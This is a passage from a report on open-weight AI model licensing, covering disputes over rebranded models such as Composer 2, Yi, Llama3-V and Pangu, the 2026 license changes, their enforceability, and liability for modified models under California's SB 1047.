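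At least one Moonshot employee objected at first. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, a post on a small blog, describes an accusatory message that an employee named Du wrote and then deleted. But on March 20, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, the company said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through the host Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

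Cursor cofounder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss" (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote that the company was following Kimi's license through its partner, according to Dataconomy. Cursor later named Kimi K2.5 in a technical report, and Rush thanked the model's developers in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

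VibecodedThis raises two plausible explanations for Moonshot's change of tone. Du may not have known about an existing deal, or the companies may have made one after Fynn's discovery. Neither company has publicly settled the question. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Fireworks running the model during reinforcement learning, so Fireworks was involved before the launch, but it is unclear whether Moonshot had authorized the arrangement by then.

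### How much of Composer 2 was Cursor's own

Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the original Kimi model and the rest into Cursor's training. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close imitation of its own program. The technical report gives these scores, with Moonshot's own figures for Kimi in parentheses:

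| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions and used to guide the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, the gain is 8.6 points over the score Cursor measured for Kimi, but 0.7 points over the score Moonshot measured. Cursor clearly improved the model for its own customers, but how much it improved the model in general depends on which baseline is right.

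The split in computing power also understates how much Cursor depended on Moonshot. Without Kimi or a similar open model, Cursor would have had to do the research, collect the data and train a base model itself. It used the same Kimi model again for Composer 2.5 in May, this time openly. According to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*, 85% of the computing power behind that version was Cursor's own, so Cursor's share had grown from about three times the computing power of Kimi's original training to almost six times.

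### Clauses that require credit

Moonshot AI had prepared for a case like this with its *Modified MIT License* (2025), which it published with Kimi K2 that July. The license adds one attribution clause to the usual permissive terms. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2" prominently in their user interface, even if they are built on derivative models. A commenter in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quoted the K2.5 version of the clause, which changes only the name.

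Cursor was well above the revenue threshold, so the public license would have required it to display Kimi's name. aiscroll's *Cursor Composer 2.5*, citing Bloomberg, puts Cursor's annualized revenue above $2 billion in February 2026, or roughly $167 million a month. Yet even Composer 2.5 appeared in Cursor's menu as "cursor-composer-2-5". Moonshot may have waived the requirement, since a developer can offer a paying partner different terms, or it may have decided not to enforce it against a valuable partner. Moonshot has not published its agreement with Fireworks.

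If Moonshot did waive the clause, the clause worked partly as a way to charge for leaving the model's name out. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor kept quiet because investors valued it as a research company and because some American customers are wary of Chinese models. A company with those worries has a reason to pay. Moonshot can then get either publicity or money from a large company that modifies its model, while small companies can rename the model for free.

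The clause preceded Composer 2 by eight months, so Moonshot cannot have written it in reaction to Cursor. It anticipated that large companies would sell its model under their own names. It may also have been following Meta, which had already introduced broader rules:

| License | Who must give credit | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative | Include the license and a notice file |
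| Llama 3, April 2024 | Anyone who distributes the model or a product that uses it | Also display "Built with Meta Llama 3" and begin the names of derivative models with "Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Anyone who distributes the model or a product that contains it | Display "Built with Llama" and begin the names of derivatives, and of models trained on its answers, with "Llama" |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Commercial products above the size thresholds | Display "Kimi K2" in the user interface |

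Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) had no display or naming rule. The Llama 3 license, which Meta (2024) published nine months later, had both, and assigned to Meta any goodwill that others built by using the name. Meta may have been reacting to derivatives with unrelated names, such as Stanford's Alpaca, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

Meta's next license revision gave modifiers more freedom in exchange for credit. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, notes that Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Other companies could now use Llama to build a competitor, but Meta also extended its naming rule to models trained on Llama's answers, so the competitor's name had to begin with "Llama".

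Moonshot's clause annoyed some people in the open-source community. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, reported that some considered it incompatible with the standard definition of open source. "Badgeware" is software whose users must display its maker's name. In reply, Duan (2025) asked whether the clause would cover a company that only used Kimi to clean the training data for its own model, and how anyone would count monthly users when the license allows sublicensing. Most of these problems don't arise with Cursor, which trained Kimi's weights directly and had revenue far above the limit.

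### Yi and a borrowed design

In November 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI released a model called Yi-34B. A developer who posts on Hugging Face as ehartford noticed that its architecture was identical to that of Meta's Llama except for the names of two components. He asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would work with Yi. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) reported the discovery alongside 01.AI's recent $1 billion valuation. Chinese media accused the company of hiding its reliance on Meta's work.

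01.AI admitted changing the names, apologized for an "oversight" and agreed to change them back. It denied intending to hide where the design came from, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*.

01.AI had trained its own weights on its own data, so this was not rebranding of released weights. An architecture is only the arrangement of a model's parts. EleutherAI explained that Meta hadn't invented the main features of Llama 2's architecture either, which came from published work by Google and several groups of Chinese researchers, among others. EleutherAI also pointed out that the episode happened because so many tools supported Llama that a developer with different naming was at a disadvantage, and that this benefited Meta.

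People on Hugging Face argued over whether copying the design brought Yi under Llama's license. A programmer who had helped adapt Llama for Hugging Face's software library replied that the library's code was not subject to that license. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how Meta would respond if someone secretly resold its weights.

### Llama3-V and a copied model

The accusation against Llama3-V had much stronger evidence behind it. Two Stanford students, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, released this image-reading model with Mustafa Aljadery on May 29, 2024. According to Caixin's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024), a GitHub user showed four days later that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese startup ModelBest.

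ModelBest had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters from the Warring States period, using scans that its researchers had spent months labeling by hand and had never published. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V could also read these characters and made identical mistakes. Similar code alone could have come from borrowing the model's design, but an independently trained model would be very unlikely to share both this ability and the same mistakes.

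Garg and Sharma apologized and said that the team had taken the model down. They admitted that its architecture was "very similar" to ModelBest's, but said that Aljadery had written the code and had not answered their request for proof of originality, according to Yicai's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. Caixin reported that they also apologized for not doing full due diligence and said that they had only promoted the model.

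ModelBest had itself built its model on Llama 3, as the model's name indicates. Meta's license required the name to begin with "Llama 3", but ModelBest had put "MiniCPM" first. The copy's name, Llama3-V, was closer to what the license required.

### Pangu and an unsettled accusation

Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The group compared statistical patterns in the two models' attention parameters, which help a model relate the words in a text to one another. It found a correlation of 0.927, far higher than it considered normal for unrelated models. The group argued that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model and trained it further.

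Huawei denied this the next day, saying it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Critics of the accusation said the measure, based on how widely parameter values vary, was too crude to show that one model descended from another. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that HonestAGI also cited an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Open-source licenses usually require people to keep such notices, so this one is consistent with Huawei reusing some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei said it did properly, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused the weights.

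Huawei had more to lose from an admission than Cursor did. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* explains that Huawei wanted to prove that its chips could train competitive models, and a model descended from Qwen would be poor proof. Later anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, alleged that the company had trained on top of competitors' models. DigiTimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reported in March 2026 that the project leader's departure had revived the dispute, but nobody had resolved it. Alibaba could have compared the two sets of weights itself, but it had not commented when the accusation appeared.

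### What rebranding costs the original developer

Composer 2 probably took few customers from Moonshot. Cursor hadn't built its business on Kimi, since its revenue in February, before the launch, was already about ten times the $200 million a year that Moonshot's financial adviser reported for Moonshot in May. Cursor's customers were also buying a model trained for Cursor's own program. The original Kimi K2.5 scored lower on CursorBench than Composer 1.5, the model that Composer 2 replaced, so few of those customers would have switched to Kimi directly.

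Moonshot risked losing recognition instead. A startup that needs to raise money benefits when investors know that a leading company chose its model, and they would not have learned this from Cursor's announcement. After the disclosure, they could read in the technical report that Cursor had chosen Kimi K2.5 based on its own tests. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Gordon (2026) later cited Cursor, the delivery company DoorDash and Thinking Machines as evidence that Kimi was making inroads in Silicon Valley. Thinking Machines had used Kimi to generate early training data for Inkling.

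In May, two months after Composer 2 appeared, Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion. The publicity may have helped, but Kimi K2.5 was already a strong model and investors were generally paying high prices for AI companies. Moonshot may also have earned money from Cursor through Fireworks, though the amount isn't public.

Any such income may not last, because a company that succeeds with a modified version of someone else's model can use the proceeds to replace it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor was training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. In April, SpaceX had obtained the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

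ModelBest had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Llama3-V received international attention that should have gone to ModelBest, but only for a few days, and the exposure then introduced many people to the original. ModelBest objected to the copying but said it was good to have recognition from international teams.

In both cases the developer gained recognition only because someone discovered the connection. A developer also can't demand payment from a company it doesn't know is using its model. Researchers are developing ways to trace models without access to their weights. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares the one-word answers that models give to a fixed set of questions. The American company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. Of the models tested, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match.

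This resemblance doesn't prove that Writer started from Qwen. Writer's service also seems to add hidden instructions to users' questions, which could affect the answers. Writer did name an open model, GLM-5.2, as the base of its next model, Palmyra x6. If tracing a model to its base becomes reliable, companies will gain less from hiding the base, and attribution clauses will be easier to enforce.

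### Whether developers released less

Rebranding does not appear to have stopped any of these developers from publishing weights. After Composer 2, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code under the same kind of attribution clause, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, and published the much larger Kimi K3 in July. The K3 license is stricter, but its new terms apply to large hosts, not to companies that rename the model. Meta published Llama 3 five months after the argument over Yi. ModelBest published another MiniCPM vision model two months after the students' apology, and Alibaba kept releasing Qwen models in many sizes after the accusation against Huawei.

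But most of these cases did the original developer little harm. 01.AI hadn't taken Meta's weights, the Llama3-V team had no business that competed with ModelBest, and Cursor ended up as Moonshot's acknowledged partner. A harder test would be a direct competitor secretly selling a developer's model to the developer's customers. Huawei competes with Alibaba in cloud computing, so its Pangu model would come close if the accusation were true. Even then, Alibaba's continued releases would show only that a company with a large cloud business could tolerate this, while a startup that depends on selling access to its model might not.

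## License changes and what they target

A developer that keeps publishing weights can still respond to resale or modification by changing the license. The wording is useful evidence of what the developer objects to, because a license has to define the conduct it restricts and the people it applies to. In 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba added restrictions, MiniMax added some and then relaxed them, and Google dropped its own. Apart from clauses about displaying a model's name, the main terms were these:

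| Date | Model | Act restricted | Who is affected | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (looser) | Meta lifts its ban on using Llama's answers to improve other models | Anyone training a model | Nothing further for this use |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 (looser) | None | Nobody | Nothing (MIT license) |
| February 2026 | MiniMax M2.5 | Nine harmful or unlawful uses | Everyone | Nothing for other commercial use |
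| April 2026 | Gemma 4 (looser) | None; earlier versions had a list of banned uses | Nobody | Nothing (Apache 2.0 license) |
| April 2026 | MiniMax M2.7 (tighter) | All commercial use, plus five harmful uses | Companies of any size | Written authorization |
| June 2026 | MiniMax M3 (looser) | Commercial use, plus the same five harmful uses | Products earning over $20 million a year | Written authorization; smaller products send a notice |
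| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tighter) | Commercial use by companies that host models | Hosts with over $20 million in total revenue in 12 months | Separate agreement |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (unchanged) | None | Nobody | Nothing (MIT license) |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Commercial use by hosts and makers of work assistants | Those with over $50 million in total revenue in 12 months | Separate license |
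| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (tighter) | Commercial use by hosts and makers of work assistants | Companies of any size | Separate license |

### Hosts and rival products

Moonshot AI's license for K3, posted on the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3*, defines "model as a service" as giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company in that business needs an agreement with Moonshot once it passes the revenue threshold. The definition excludes products that build K3 into a particular feature and services that only relay requests to another host. Companies can also use K3 internally without an agreement.

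The $20 million threshold counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from Kimi. Huxiu notes that a startup with $19 million in revenue, all from selling access to models, needs no agreement, while a cloud company earning $10 billion could need one as soon as it starts offering K3. The number of hosts that need an agreement depends on the country. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025.

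The clause also covers uses other than hosting. A company that meets both conditions needs an agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", so a large cloud company would apparently need one even to put K3 in a shopping assistant.

Alibaba restricted competing products as well as hosts. eWeek (2026) reports that the $50 million threshold for Qwen3.8-Max applies to companies that host models or sell an "AI work assistant". Later that month Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with no threshold, so even a two-person company in either business needs a license. The license text from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, defines a work assistant as an independent product mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. It gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples and leaves out translation tools and shopping assistants. The definition's only apparent purpose is to protect Qoder and QwenWork.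 Cursor's code editor would probably fall outside Moonshot's definition of a host, but it would need a license from Alibaba.

Alibaba may have dropped the threshold because small companies can afford to run this model. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion at a time. The model is also an early preview of the next generation's design, so the terms may not last.

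Earlier licenses singled out large companies by their number of users. Meta's Llama 2 license required a company to request permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Alibaba's first license, the *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (Alibaba Cloud, 2023), set the threshold at 100 million. These thresholds cover social networks and other consumer platforms, but they can miss hosts, which can earn a great deal from a few thousand business customers. The 2026 licenses are better designed to cover resale.

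Alibaba's new terms also came with a more open release. Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first model of its class with published weights, since Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed. As in the release game, the prospect of a license fee may have persuaded Alibaba to publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. Outsiders gained access to a stronger model even though the license terms became more restrictive, and a comparison of license texts alone would miss that gain.

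Alibaba reserved some features for its own hosted version, which accepts images, handles longer inputs by default and includes built-in tools. The published weights provide none of these, so other hosts can't get them by ignoring the license.

### MiniMax reverses itself

MiniMax imposed the broadest restriction and withdrew most of it within about two months. In February, MiniMax (2026) let companies use M2.5 commercially without asking permission. The M2.7 license from MiniMax (2026) then required written authorization for every commercial use, including the sale of fine-tuned versions. A user in MiniMax's discussion thread linked to a milder license that had been in the model's files six hours before the public release. This late change is consistent with Ryan Lee's account of a dispute inside the company over whether to release the model at all. The restriction may have been necessary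 to persuade those who opposed the release.

For M3, MiniMax requires authorization only if the products that use the model earn more than $20 million a year. Sellers below that threshold only have to email a one-time notice. Because the threshold doesn't count a company's other income, a large cloud provider could host M3 without authorization until that service earned more than $20 million a year.

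These terms don't fit well with the reason Lee gave for tightening the previous license, which was that careless hosts were serving poor copies under MiniMax's name. Under the M3 license, a small, careless host needs no approval but must display "Built with MiniMax M3". The notice tells MiniMax who is hosting the model, if the host sends it. But a company concerned mainly about its reputation would have controlled the use of its name. A revenue threshold makes more sense for a company that wants a share of large customers' income.

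User complaints probably contributed to the reversal. On MiniMax's page for M3, several people thanked the company for listening to criticism of M2.7, although one still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous. Huxiu adds that restrictions make a model harder to adopt when models of similar quality are available under the MIT license. Downstream companies can therefore also push a developer toward looser terms by threatening to use another model.

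### Nothing new on stripping or value edits

None of the tightened licenses adds a restriction on removing safeguards or changing a model's values. Moonshot's license explicitly allows people to "fine-tune, or otherwise modify" K3, and the Flash-Next license allows fine-tuning and derivative works. The limits that eWeek and Huxiu report in the Qwen3.8-Max license depend only on type of business and revenue.

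MiniMax shortened its list of prohibited uses from nine to five in the same license that banned commercial use. It dropped rules against defaming or harassing people, misusing personal information, and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, along with a general rule against breaking the law or infringing other people's rights. The remaining rules forbid military use, exploiting minors, harmful disinformation, hate speech, and content that "applicable laws" prohibit. The last two restrict how people use a model but don't stop them from modifying it. Someone who used a model like GPT-4chan to post abuse would break the hate speech rule. The rule on unlawful content might cover political answers in China, but it wouldn't in most other countries.

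This supports the release game's prediction that developers would aim license terms at large, identifiable companies that make money from a model. Developers may still worry about stripping but leave it out of their licenses because anonymous modifiers would ignore the terms.

The evidence also comes from only three companies over about five months, and at least two of them had other reasons to seek revenue. MiniMax had recently listed its shares, and Outlook Business reports that Moonshot was preparing for a possible listing in Hong Kong. Resale alone can't explain the timing of Moonshot's change, because other companies were already hosting its models under the earlier license. But K3 was a much stronger product, and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis judged its performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A host has little reason to pay for a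 model it could replace with a free one, so Moonshot may have waited to change its license until it had a model worth paying for.

Not every new restriction that year was commercial, either. MiniMax's license for its H3 video model excludes several countries for legal reasons.

### Google drops its use restrictions

Google reduced the rules in Gemma's license as the models became more capable, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of misuse determined license terms. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover models before Gemma 4, ban everything on a separate list of prohibited uses. Anyone who passes on a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Google reserves the right to restrict use that violates the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and can end a violator's license, after which the violator must delete every copy. The terms also apply to models that people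 train on Gemma's answers to imitate it.

In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, its most capable open model family so far, under the Apache 2.0 license, which has none of these restrictions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the change is meant to give developers autonomy, control and clarity, without "prescriptive terms of service". The post doesn't discuss misuse. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google presented these variants as a success, so it evidently didn't see modification in general as a reason for stricter terms.

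Google may still have worried about misuse and concluded that the old terms did little to prevent it. It can't remotely disable a downloaded model, and many modifiers had already replaced Gemma's license with a more permissive one. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, and Google keeps its stronger Gemini models closed. The license change is therefore good evidence that fear of misuse didn't determine Gemma's license terms, but much weaker evidence about which models Google was willing to publish.

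Other developers have moved toward permissive terms. According to Huxiu, Z.AI released its early ChatGLM-6B model only for noncommercial research, then let companies that registered use the model's successors commercially for free. Since GLM-4.5, it has released its flagship open models under the MIT license.

Developers have also loosened bans on using one model to improve another. Meta lifted its ban with Llama 3.1. MiniMax's early 2025 license had a similar ban, but its M2.5 license does not. Developers may have concluded that they couldn't enforce these bans, since a model's answers spread across the internet without any record of where they came from.

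Nvidia, which makes money from hardware rather than charging hosts, has adopted OpenMDW, a permissive license written for models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the license's own site, counts 48 groups of releases under the license from 12 publishers. Nvidia published 30 of the 48 groups, so the total mostly reflects one company's policy. The coding company Poolside and the model developer Arcee AI have also adopted the license.

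### What the terms have earned

Some hosts have agreed to pay Moonshot, but no published accounts show how much. Chinasoft International, a Chinese technology services company, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement on July 20, 2026, a week before Moonshot published K3's weights. Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the cloud company DigitalOcean, also confirmed a commercial agreement to Reuters, according to Huxiu. In return, DigitalOcean gets early access to the next model and help running K3 efficiently. These benefits give a host a reason to pay even if it doubts that Moonshot would win in court.

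A deal with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are in talks with Moonshot over a revenue share of up to 30%, would involve far more money. Outlook Business reports that, as of late August, the companies had not settled the split, access to data or how to audit the number of tokens served. Moonshot can't see what happens on another company's servers, so without an audit a host could underreport its K3 revenue and pay less than it owed.

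On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the marketplace OpenRouter already listed K3 from seven providers. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If Moonshot took 30% of the output price, a host would pay it $4.50 and keep $10.50 for computing costs and profit. Hosts that owed Moonshot nothing could afford to charge less, so the matching prices may reflect fees. The hosts may also just have copied Moonshot's price on the first day, when demand was high.

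The license also gives Moonshot's certified partners a selling point, because companies that use K3 through them are exempt from both the hosting rule and the rule about displaying Kimi's name. A business in Cursor's position could therefore leave the name out by buying from a certified partner.

Moonshot also benefits from delaying the release of its weights, which requires no legal enforcement. It sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights. Willison (2026) reports that it also launched K3.1 Pro first on its paid service and promised the weights by November 4.

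Requiring contracts lets Moonshot collect money from American hosts, but it could also help American officials cut the company off from those hosts. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that American law might treat a downloaded model as exempt information. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, which the government could block or sanction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that he might put the company on a trade blacklist.

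Alibaba also plans to collect a share of revenue from large companies that host its model, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights*. MiniMax sells some of its licenses through a partner. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* offers a fixed monthly license or annual volume pricing but doesn't publish rates. Huxiu concludes that the new terms have mostly given developers a chance to negotiate, and that no financial report yet shows significant revenue from the terms.

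### Charging more while giving the weights away

By contrast, DeepSeek published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT license on August 13, 2026, and raised its own prices the same day. The peak price of output rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, an increase of 350%.

When a developer releases weights under a permissive license, raising its own prices makes it easier for other hosts to undercut it. Suppose a host spends 10 yuan to produce a million tokens. It would lose money by matching DeepSeek's old price, but at the new peak price it could charge 20 yuan, 7 less than DeepSeek, and make a profit of 10. The host's cost is hypothetical, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt. A developer whose main worry was losing customers to hosts would be unlikely to raise its prices this much without also restricting hosting.

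DeepSeek may believe that hosts can't match its costs. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, quoted by Huxiu, its founder Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek set prices to recover its investment in ten months and that third parties could not do so at those costs. Huxiu points out that this advantage may be less decisive now that higher prices leave hosts more margin. DeepSeek may also lack the chips to serve everyone at peak times, in which case it loses little when some customers go elsewhere.

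Z.AI has had better results with a similar policy. It raised its prices for access by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still rose by 400%. Demand for AI agents was growing quickly everywhere, which probably explains the increase, but free weights evidently didn't prevent it. Z.AI also depends less on selling access than Moonshot does. In 2025 it earned 534 million of its 724 million yuan in revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. Those customers pay for the installation and support, even though anyone can download the weights.

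### Three software companies that changed their licenses

Huxiu compares the new model licenses to license changes by MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, whose open-source products other companies were selling as services. The comparison is helpful because enough time has passed to see what the companies selling those services did next.

Until October 2018, MongoDB released its database under the AGPL, a license that requires companies that offer a modified version over a network to share their changes. A user in MiniMax's discussion thread recommended the AGPL as a way to deal with hosts. MongoDB had found it inadequate because a cloud company could comply and still sell the database without paying. MongoDB's replacement license requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the software that runs the whole service, which large cloud companies were unlikely to do.

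Amazon responded in January 2019 with DocumentDB, its own database that accepts many of MongoDB's commands. Alibaba's cloud business instead made a deal with MongoDB that year to offer an authorized version. MongoDB's revenue grew from $267 million in the year ending January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later, mostly from its own hosted service. That service was already growing quickly before the license changed, so it is unclear how much the new terms contributed.

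Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, dropped the Apache license in January 2021. Within a week, Amazon announced that it would continue the last Apache-licensed version as a separate project, now called OpenSearch. Elastic added the AGPL as a license option in 2024. Its founder, Shay Banon, said that the 2021 change had worked because Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two. By that account, Elastic cared more about stopping Amazon from selling Elasticsearch than about being paid by Amazon.

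HashiCorp's license change in August 2023 is closer to Alibaba's clause on work assistants, because it restricted competing products of any size, not only cloud hosting. Smaller rivals helped start OpenTofu, a separate version of HashiCorp's Terraform software, and OpenTofu joined the Linux Foundation in September. HashiCorp kept its new license, and IBM later bought the company for $6.4 billion.

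In two of the three cases, competitors took the last permissive version and developed it themselves. That is harder with a model. A company can keep fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 under its old license, but producing something as good as K3 would take a huge training run. Old models also lose value faster than old databases. Moonshot should therefore have more bargaining power than Elastic had, as long as no other developer offers a comparable model for free. But DeepSeek and Z.AI both publish strong models under the MIT license, so a host that refuses Moonshot's terms can switch to one of theirs instead of developing its own.

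### Enforcing a license on weights

MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp owned copyright in code that people had written, but a developer's claim to copyright in weights is less certain. American copyright protects original expression by human authors, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone is not enough. A training algorithm sets the weights, so a court might find that they have no human author. A developer could reply that its staff shaped the weights by choosing the data, the design and the goals of training. European law separately protects investment in databases, but the European Court of Justice has limited this right to investment in collecting existing data, so it may not cover weights, which are new data created by training.

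Whether copyright protects weights affects who has to obey the license. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source license can be copyright infringement. If copyright protects weights, a developer can sue anyone who copies them without meeting the license's conditions, including someone who never read it.

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on disc and resold the listings online. An appeals court enforced the disc's license against him, even assuming that copyright didn't protect the listings, but said the license would not bind a stranger who found the disc on the street. A host that downloads K3 from Moonshot's page is in much the same position as Zeidenberg, while one that gets the weights from a copy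 someone else re-uploaded is closer to the stranger.

Other courts might reject even the claim against the first host. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court dismissed a website's complaint that Google had breached the site's terms of use by copying its song lyrics. The court held that the claim was really about copying, which federal copyright law governs, so the website couldn't sue under state contract law.

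The new licenses do little to make a contract claim easier. MiniMax's M2.5 license was governed by Singapore law, required disputes to be arbitrated there, and required anyone whose license ended to delete the model. MiniMax's next two licenses restrict commercial use more but omit these terms. The K3 and Flash-Next licenses also name no court or governing law. None of these licenses sets an amount that a violator must pay, so a developer would have to prove its losses or, if copyright applies, use the remedies in copyright law.

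A license that a court might not uphold may still be enough to make a large host pay a fee. In the release game, a host paid a fee of 3 to avoid a penalty of 12 if its chance of having to pay the penalty was at least 0.25. If a court would uphold the license half the time, a company that advertises K3 has about a 0.5 chance of paying the penalty, because the developer is almost certain to notice, so it will prefer the fee. If a host sells the model under another name and the developer would detect this only a fifth of the time, the chance falls to 0.1. The host would then refuse even a fee of 2, the smallest that made release worthwhile for the developer.

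Trademark law gives developers a more reliable claim, but only over their names. Elastic sued Amazon in 2019 for using the name Elasticsearch, and Amazon stopped using it for its service after a settlement in 2022. Hosts that sell a model under a new name avoid such claims but lose the benefit of the original's reputation.

If courts ruled that developers couldn't enforce licenses on weights, companies that depend on hosting fees would have less reason to publish, as in the release game without a license fee. Moonshot could still sell hosts early access and technical help, or wait longer before publishing. DeepSeek and Z.AI don't charge hosts for their MIT-licensed models, so they would have little reason to change.

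## Laws that assign responsibility for modified models

A license governs what a modifier owes the developer, but legislators can also decide what the developer owes other people when a modified model causes harm. In the release game, the developer earned 11 − 5m by releasing and 10 by withholding, where m is the marginal risk. The 5 could be the developer's one-tenth share of a total harm of 50. If a law raised that share to half, the developer would earn 11 − 25m by releasing, and would release only models with a marginal risk below 0.04, down from 0.2. A law that held the modifier responsible instead would leave the limit at 0.2 if nobody could find the modifier.

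### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

California came close to placing much of this responsibility on developers in 2024. The final text of state senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Before training began, they would also have had to write down how their tests would assess later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

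A modifier became the responsible developer only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Supporters and critics both assumed that the original developer would be responsible for any smaller modification.

The bill's wording didn't quite match that assumption. Its list of derivatives included fine-tuned copies below the computing limit only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the list left out a copy fine-tuned for $50 to remove its refusals, but included one whose refusals were removed by editing the weights directly. Legislators probably didn't intend this distinction, and a court might have ignored it, since the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for the removal of safeguards.

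The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which resembles a marginal-risk test. But "elsewhere" meant sources other than a covered model or its derivatives, so a developer apparently couldn't have used this exclusion by pointing to a rival's equally capable model if the bill covered that model too. OpenAI and Thinking Machines later made such comparisons with rivals' models when they judged their own releases.

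According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first serious violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a $200 million training run, those limits are $20 million and $60 million. Damages could have mattered more than penalties. A 1% chance of having to pay for a $500 million catastrophe means $5 million in expected damages, compared with $0.2 million for the same chance of the maximum first penalty. The developer couldn't have used its license to pass liability for damages on to modifiers, because the bill made such clauses void.

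### Predictions that releases would stop

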